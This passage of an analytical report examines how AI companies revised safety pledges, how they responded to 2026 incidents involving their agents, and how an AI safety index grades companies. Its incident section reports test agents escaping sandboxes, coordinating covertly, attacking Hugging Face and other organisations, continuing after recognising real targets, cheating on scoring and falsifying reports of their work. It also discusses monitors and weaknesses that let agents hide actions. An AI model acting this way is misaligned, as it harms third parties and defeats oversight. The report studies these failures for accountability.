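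Earlier that April the company had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It used that freedom in November when it postponed a training run by six weeks, which its published policy probably did not require. A company can therefore be willing to pause without having promised to, but outsiders cannot predict when it will.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months before version 3.0, OpenAI had made its promises depend on other companies. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower, regardless of what other companies did.

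In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that framework and added a clause about competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI argued that the world's total risk matters more than any one company's share.

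Anthropic had added a similar clause in a footnote in October 2024, saying that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might decide whether to adopt its own protocols based on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

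Each clause is sensible by itself. If a competitor's unprotected model can already help people make weapons, withholding a second model may protect very few people. But when every company has such a clause, the least careful company can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the offender limits the damage, but that is a very low standard if the offender has almost no protections.

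Under these clauses, it also matters who decides that a rival has behaved badly. A company that wants to release a model has a strong motive to judge its competitors' safeguards harshly, and it can rarely inspect them. The requirement to announce the adjustment is therefore the most valuable part of OpenAI's clause. It lets outsiders dispute the reason, and OpenAI would break a clear promise if it lowered its requirements without saying so.

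Anthropic's version 3.0 went further than any of these clauses. The 2024 footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements only after a rival had done something dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic gave up the general promise because it expected that a rival would do something dangerous.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some critics say Anthropic broke an even earlier promise, not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The accusation became common in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models on many tests. People who had spoken to Anthropic's leaders in its early years said they had come away believing the company would stay slightly behind the frontier and do safety research on models that others had already matched.

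Nobody has produced a document in which Anthropic made this promise. The closest public statement is from March 2023, when Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish work on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first Claude and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic was describing what it had done so far and made no commitment about future models, though a reader could easily take the statement as a policy of not going first. The following month, *TechCrunch* reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic described plans for a model ten times more capable than the best then available.

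If the private conversations went as people remember them, Anthropic told safety advocates and investors different things about the same plans. That would be worse than revising a published policy, since neither group could check what the other was told. The accusation is plausible, but it is unproven because memories of informal talks are unreliable and a founder describing a current strategy can sound as though he is promising to keep it. Safety advocates should give no weight to an assurance that a company will not put in writing.

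### What the safety frameworks were meant to be

Anthropic's promise to pause was in writing, but people still disagree about what it meant. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. In July 2025, seven months before version 3.0, he told 80,000 Hours that many people had misunderstood these policies as promises to stop regardless of what everyone else was doing, which he said "was never the intent."

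He said the policies were meant to push companies to develop protections in time, since a company that fell short would at least be embarrassed, and to give governments a prototype for regulation. Companies were supposed to publish an imperfect version and improve it, as they do with products, and he was surprised that people saw revisions as a betrayal. If rivals were going ahead anyway, he thought it would be wrong for Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier "to stand on ceremony".

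METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original guidance, supports much of this. It warns that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rush ahead, and suggests that companies write some flexibility into their policies. A company could continue scaling if it thought the risks from others were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including lobbying intensely for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

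Yet the guidance also contains the idea that Karnofsky says people read into it. METR lists a developer's being prepared to pause until its protections improve as a key component, and says a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause in the most extreme cases. It also says that adopting a policy should be "a strong and reliable signal" of how the company will react to danger. A policy can't be such a signal if people expect the company to drop the difficult parts when they become inconvenient.

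The policy Anthropic adopted also matters more than METR's suggestion. Its first version had a very narrow exception based on rivals' actions. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, it would consult governments first. But in a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

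Anthropic's descriptions of the policy were even less conditional. Responding to the British government's work on such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the protocols' most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Karnofsky gave his interview, opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The October 2024 footnote qualified this commitment, but few readers would have guessed that from the opening. GovAI, which studied the policy independently, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

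Some people relied on that reading. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay written soon after the first policies appeared, argued that people who wanted a pause in AI development should publicly support these policies as a more concrete way to get one. Anyone it persuaded would have put less effort into campaigning for a pause required by law. After version 3.0, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be relied on.

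Karnofsky conceded part of the critics' case when he told 80,000 Hours that many of these policies commit, or appear to commit, companies to pausing alone, and that some companies may have made promises they believed at the time but would not have kept. Wiblin observed that companies had an obvious reason not to advertise the exceptions, since doing so "doesn't sound very good". The strongest point against Anthropic is that it benefited for more than two years from being seen as the company that had promised to stop, and did little to correct that impression.

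Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy, with the approval of its board and after consulting the trust. It followed a public process, so it did not break the policy in a legal sense. But the right to amend a promise doesn't make the original promise conditional, and the critics correctly describe what Anthropic said it would do. Karnofsky is right about what he and METR had in mind, and probably right that a long pause by Anthropic alone would have done limited good.

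Karnofsky said that if he ran an AI company, he would not use a fixed threshold of ability to decide when to stop. If a system could cause unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that this was its goal, he would stop building it and do safety research instead. If he couldn't tell what its goals were, he would ask whether pausing would persuade governments and competitors to act or just make them laugh. This approach leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, which a pause commitment was supposed to avoid, though it may still be a wise way to decide.

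If a company has promised to stop when a model crosses a fixed threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the latest model falls just short, and the tests are uncertain enough to allow that conclusion. A strict promise can therefore make the company's safety assessments less honest unless someone independent decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### How to score a changed promise

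Companies will have to revise some promises because they made them before anyone understood the technology well. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. To tell a reasonable revision from a broken promise, outsiders can check whether the company announced the change in advance, whether it gave a reason, and whether it loosened the promise just as keeping it began to require a sacrifice.

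| Promise | Announced in advance? | Reason given? | Loosened as it began to bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent of computing power | No | No | Yes, the team was asking for chips |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes, the release was experimental | Yes, the model was ready to launch |
| Anthropic's security against insiders | No, the same day | Yes | Yes, eight days before it first applied |
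| Anthropic's promise to pause | No, the same day | Yes, at length | Probably, as one threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| OpenAI's limits regardless of rivals | No, the same day | Yes | Unclear |

OpenAI's handling of the 20 per cent promise scores worst, because the company never admitted that anything had changed. Anthropic explained itself most fully, in enough detail for critics to dispute specific claims. But none of these companies gave advance notice. Publishing a proposed change a month or two before adopting it would give employees, trustees and outside experts time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

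When a company changes a safety promise, the timing deserves the most weight. A company can always find a reason for the change and announce it early, but it is much harder to explain why the promise seemed right for years and wrong in the week it began to hurt its business. Timing is still not proof of bad faith, since a company may learn that a rule is badly designed only when it tries to apply it. In that case it should replace the rule with something equally demanding.

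The companies made their newest promises on 29 September 2026, when executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

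Parts of the accord are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor and set up a committee, but not whether its internal controls work well. xAI, which has signed this time, has the most to change, since it named no outside testers when the Future of Life Institute compared the companies in June.

It is too early to say whether anyone has kept the accord, and so far it has required little of the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that, within six months of making such commitments, companies report what they have done, which here would mean by the end of March 2027. A harder test will come when an auditor first objects to a model that a company is about to release. If the company then narrows the auditor's job or redefines what counts as a serious risk, the fact that it did so only after the objection will matter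 more than the reasons it gives.

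## What did the companies do when their own systems caused harm?

In the summer of 2026, several companies were unprepared when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems without permission.

Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking ability, which companies run to decide what protections a model needs before release. For these tests, the companies turn off many of the usual safeguards and rely on a sealed computing environment, called a sandbox, to keep the model off the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many had impossible tasks,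 and they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, so test machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet and the models did not have to break out. Three Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise. One model, Opus 4.7, worked out that its target was real and carried on, while the newest stopped when it realised this.

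Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at another company during a test, according to Andrey, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AI. A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused.

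### How long did people have to wait?

The table compares the companies' incidents. A dash means that the detail is unconfirmed, and is not evidence that the company hid it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When it told the public | Who disclosed first | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Tighter sandboxes, more monitoring, new rules for stopping a test |
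| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, with one still not reached on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Automatic blocking of escapes, stricter rules for outside testers |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta: one company | – | – | – | 5 August | Apparently Meta | – |

Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI connected it to its own agents. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. By then Hugging Face had caught the intruder, reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's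 data.

Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to notice its incidents. The earliest happened in April, 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic found them. It then took three days, including a weekend, to start telling the organisations, and six days to tell the public. OpenAI was faster at both steps, and stolen passwords can cause further damage over a weekend. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet, whereas the attack OpenAI admitted to was already public.

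OpenAI also disclosed the details in stages. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. Its August report added that a separate research model, from the same family as its next product, Astra, had gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would have thought the problem was less closely related to OpenAI's products than it was.

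The full extent is still unknown. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of records for more cases, and that Hugging Face remained the most serious it had found.

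### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the same board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

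OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The leaders handling the July failure did not understand how important the message board was. OpenAI also had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

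This is the most damaging fact about OpenAI's conduct, because the company already had the protection and only needed to use it more widely. OpenAI says it concentrated monitoring on training and on agents used inside the company, where it thought the risk was highest. That could be an honest misjudgement. But its decision to restart the tests within two days, after agents had taken over part of its own system, is harder to excuse.

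Anthropic made a similar mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence for its tests and usually reviewed only a sample of the records. When the company searched 141,006 test runs, it found all three incidents within two days, and it could have found the first months earlier.

Both companies have since built alarms that work while a test is running. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's system automatically pauses the activity if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes, but OpenAI says that staff do the pausing and that full automation is a goal. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before it happens, then ends the task. Blocking first is safer because agents can do a great deal in half an hour.

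### What the responses cost

The companies also stopped some of their work, and nearly all of it has started again.

| What stopped | For how long | Has it resumed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | On hold until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Yes |
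| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models | From 23 July, with outside tests stopped for longer than internal ones | Yes, by 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly, by 31 August |

OpenAI said in August that its response had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", though it kept running smaller experiments during the pause. According to its statement that month, it moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, while much of its other work on Astra waited. A company that only wanted to catch up would have moved its most profitable work first. But OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its report on the attack.

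The September pause is better evidence of caution than the August one. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models, although the harm was much smaller than in July. It then set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws before resuming. The pause therefore led to real improvements. But training resumed on 1 October, and the public did not learn this until 22 days later, on 23 October.

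OpenAI kept selling its existing models during all of these pauses, but shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did withhold a product from customers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. If GPT-6.2 took its place, the delay lasted between 17 and 47 days, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release Astra. Assuming for illustration that the new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue of about $70 billion a year by 5 per cent, the delay would have cost between about $160 million and $450 million, less than three days' revenue. Releasing an agent that ignored its limits would also have been bad for business, so even a company indifferent to societal risk might have held it back.

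Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but not in response to the break-ins. It began moving them in early April, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer, before it knew of the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer alongside the paused training, which makes it easy to overstate how much Anthropic gave up because of the incidents.

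That makes it better evidence of Anthropic's priorities. Product teams also stopped developing most new features, and no outsider had forced the company to act by exposing a failure. Anthropic did have a commercial motive, because it worried that well-equipped attackers would steal its models. Two other early decisions are harder to explain by commercial motives. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them.

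### Restraint or damage control?

On a generous reading, the companies showed that they would give up progress for safety. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether it chooses to take that time or has to. By that definition, a two-week pause can be adequate if it is long enough to fix the problem. The strongest evidence for this reading is OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic's decisions before July, and Anthropic's disclosure to organisations that had noticed nothing.

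A critic could say that the companies created the danger, failed to look for it, and acted once somebody caught them. Both already knew about part of the problem. OpenAI observed in July that one of its new models often kept looking for a way around its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. This persistence makes an agent more useful and easier to sell, but it also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

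Haste may have caused some of the harm done by Anthropic's models. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. When it froze the environments, it found problems in over 10 per cent of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To see what such flaws do, researchers later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree, but the company suspects that imperfections in its checks contributed to the real incidents.

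The companies were also under political pressure by the time they announced their reforms. On 23 July, two members of Congress, citing OpenAI's disclosure, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told Altman to preserve all materials from the incident, which is a usual step before an investigation or lawsuit. They also wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure. OpenAI published its new standards two weeks later.

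But legal threats cannot fully explain what the companies did. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July, before the bill and the letter, and Anthropic began its review on the day the bill appeared. Embarrassment better explains the timing. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also more favourable to the company than its second. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. A month later, when it also had the British institute's findings to explain, it named two alignment problems: its models had reasoned away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its view publicly, but outsiders should be wary of any company's first explanation.

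The hostile reading therefore fits what the companies did before and during July better, though the generous one fits some of what they did before anyone had exposed them and after the initial shock. Both companies have now accepted delays of a few weeks to fix a danger they understood, but they were much less willing to spend money looking for unknown dangers, even though that would have cost less. Engineers could fix every problem so far within weeks, so it is hard to predict from these events what either company would do if a repair took a year.

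### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment and received more than a thousand complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and thought the cheating research would be useful. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of what they appeared to have done.

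OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the broad terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and that they changed emphasis and tone after its feedback. The larger limitation is that they were not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and did not do so. They can therefore tell the public how the agents behaved, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's own account to learn whether managers ignored warnings.

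A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted laws to compel that access after serious incidents. The complaint about the terms is fair, but three outsiders with six days and a thousand records still found out far more than the public could have learned from a press release.

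METR and Redwood have since looked at OpenAI's defences too. On 22 October they reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

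### A company that looks harder finds more

Much of the evidence against OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their own reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from what OpenAI admitted in its technical account. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on Anthropic's August post, summed up the reason for pausing the riskiest training as "holy hell have you seen the data we are training on". Both criticisms are justified, but a company that had published nothing would not have faced them.

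Companies also choose whether to search, and how much they search largely determines what they find. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. If it had checked a random 1 per cent of the runs, it would have had about a 94 per cent chance (0.99⁶) of missing all six. If it had missed them, it could truthfully have announced that a review had found no break-ins. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 organisations similarly depends on both how badly its agents behaved and how many records it searched, so comparing it with another company's count would reveal little about which is safer.

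The same problem affects companies missing from the list. xAI, which had named no outside testers by June, does not appear in Andrey's account of the summer's incidents, but that is only weak evidence that its agents behaved well. Similarly, Google and Meta should not get credit for having fewer confirmed dates in the table.

METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. If every company had to track and investigate incidents this way, candid companies would suffer less by comparison. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, but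 a company that has not searched its records may have nothing to report. Companies therefore also need to be required to search their records, with somebody outside the company checking how thorough the search was.

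## How should the evidence be weighed, and how far can published scorecards be trusted?

Companies decide how hard to search for their own failures, so outsiders have to judge them on incomplete records. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky advised either comparing a company's whole record with its competitors', giving its decisions more weight than its words, or trusting no AI company at all. He says people can do good work on AI safety without trusting any of them.

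He believes anyone who reads the news can make the comparison. To persuade a recruit, he would list 20 things Anthropic has done that show serious responsibility compared with its competitors. But a recruiter's list contains only the evidence that favours the company. A company that makes hundreds of decisions a year could probably fill such a list even if it cared little about societal risk. A fair comparison also needs a list of the company's failures, and both lists for every competitor.

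### The best of a bad group

Karnofsky compares companies with their competitors because a business that is trying to succeed will not act like a nonprofit. That standard is sensible for someone choosing between employers, but it cannot show whether any of them does more good than harm. For example, if four hypothetical companies raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1, 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, the first would be the most responsible, but the world would still be safer without it.

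A company can also rise in a ranking while its score falls. Alibaba Cloud came eighth in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, with a score of 0.98. In July 2026 it came sixth with 0.87, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek had fallen much further.

People easily mistake a high rank for a good result. Independent experts graded Anthropic above every other AI company, but gave it only a C+. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls Anthropic the safest AI company in the world on the strength of those experts' judgment, and is wrong to see a contradiction in its reported link to the bombing of the school in Minab.

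Whether the comparison is enough depends on the decision. A safety researcher who will work for one of these companies in any case mainly needs to know which is best, while a legislator deciding what to permit needs to know whether even the best is good enough. Karnofsky's other option, trusting nobody, suits the legislator, since a law has to work on careless companies too. It is less helpful to a researcher with a job offer, who has to make some guess about the employer.

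### Turning signs into odds

An outsider can combine many signs by starting with the odds that a company puts risk first and multiplying them once for each sign. The multiplier is the chance that such a company would show the sign, divided by the chance that an indifferent company would. A multiplier above 1 counts in the company's favour.

Suppose an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent probability, that a company puts societal risk before revenue. The company then publishes a safety framework, delays a model at real cost and weakens a pledge. The numbers in this example are invented.

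| Sign | Multiplier | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |
| Publishes a safety framework | 1.2 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Delays a model at real cost | 3 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| Weakens a pledge | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | 37.5% |

The framework barely changes the outsider's odds that the company puts risk first, because most indifferent companies would publish one too. The delay triples the odds, but the weakened pledge then halves them, which undoes most of the gain. Overall, the record raises the odds somewhat, but not enough to make it likely that the company puts risk first.

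The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. The three multipliers multiply to 1.8, so somebody who began at even odds would end at 64 per cent, and somebody who began at 1 to 9 would end at 17 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about every event in a company's history and still disagree about the company. If they write the numbers down, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the starting odds.

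Whether 37.5 per cent is enough to trust a company depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly trusting a company would do three times as much harm as wrongly distrusting it, an outsider should trust it only when the probability is above 75 per cent. The figure also reflects only the company's priorities, and a company that sincerely puts risk first can still do net harm, for instance by speeding up its rivals.

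Multiplying works only when each sign adds something new. If a company delays a model and then issues a press release about it, the release adds almost nothing. Anyone who counted it as a second delay would multiply the odds by 3 twice and reach 64 per cent instead of 37.5.

Double counting is harder to notice when two signs look different but have the same cause. A large developer's safety framework and its anonymous reporting channel for employees may both exist only because California's law requires them, so an outsider should not count them as two signs of concern about risk. Bad news can also be counted more than once. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is one weakened pledge, even though it appears in the institute's index, in news reports and in many critics' essays.

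For each new sign, an outsider should ask how much more likely it is to come from a serious company than from an indifferent one, given the signs already counted. If it is equally likely from both, its multiplier is 1 and the odds that the company is serious don't change.

### How the AI Safety Index works

Few people will do this for nine companies, so many rely on scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected evidence for each indicator from company documents, research papers, news reports and their own 35-question survey. They gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

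The reviewers graded each company in the domains they knew best. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score. It uses the American system, in which an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3.

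| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
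| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute asked reviewers to grade against an absolute standard, so the grades show whether reviewers thought each company was good enough, as well as how it ranked. Reviewers were harshest on existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

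### Does the order depend on the weights?

The overall score gives existential safety the same weight as information sharing. Someone worried mainly about extinction would give existential safety much more weight. The table shows averages recalculated from the published letter grades, first with equal weights and then with half the weight on existential safety and a tenth on each of the other domains.

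| Company | Published score | Letter grades, equal weights | Half the weight on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.57 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The averages of the letter grades are lower than the published scores, apparently because the institute rounds grades down. Moving half the weight to existential safety keeps the ranking the same but lowers every score and shrinks Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.45 to 0.27. A reader who cares most about extinction should therefore think less of all these companies and see less difference between the top two.

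Changing the weights of the six domains could not reverse the order of the top four companies if only letter grades are used. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. However, the institute reports that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, although both it and Anthropic have a C+, so OpenAI would come first if that domain counted for nearly everything.

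The weights inside each domain matter more, and nobody outside the panel knows what they were. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Between those editions, the company dropped its promise to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade could be reasonable, because the new framework also added regular risk reports and outside reviews. But the grade would mislead anyone who thought the promise to pause was the most important part of the framework.

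Small changes in a grade mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the two editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have caused that drop by marking OpenAI a full letter lower. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since December. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

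### What the index misses and what it rewards

The institute admits that it relies mainly on what companies publish and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture. A company can therefore get a low grade because it is careless or because it is secretive.

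Counting secrecy against a company is fair when the company could easily explain itself, but the panel had to allow for different customs in China, where companies make fewer voluntary promises, partly because regulators tell them what to do. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, though it still criticised Z.ai and Alibaba for leaving their plans for highly advanced AI to the government.

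The evidence is also getting old. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting it on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic postponed a training run. On 2 December the institute's home page still listed the summer edition as its latest. Last year's winter edition appeared in December, so a new one may come soon.

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators have more to do with the institute's own activities and policy views than with how safely a company operates. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI did not, although it had answered the previous one. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The chief executive of Z.ai had signed, as had fifteen current staff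 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders had.

A company can take the danger seriously and still consider a ban unworkable, so the second indicator partly measures agreement with one policy. However, the indicator has little effect on the scores. If the ten indicators counted equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and going from an F to an A+ on one would add only about 0.07 points. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points between the two editions. Refusing the survey probably lowered it by more than 0.07, because xAI's answers could have supplied evidence for other indicators, but the reviewers also cited large gaps in the company's testing and the sexual images that people made with Grok.

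The institute's views may have more influence through its choice of reviewers. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers sceptical of such risks might have given much higher absolute grades. How they would have ranked the companies is harder to predict, but one indicator rewards companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. That indicator helps Anthropic and hurts Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, regardless of what either company does to prevent them.

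Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though business customers can then add the controls they need. But anyone who downloads a model can also remove its controls. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a serious concern, but a company can publish weights and still write the safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

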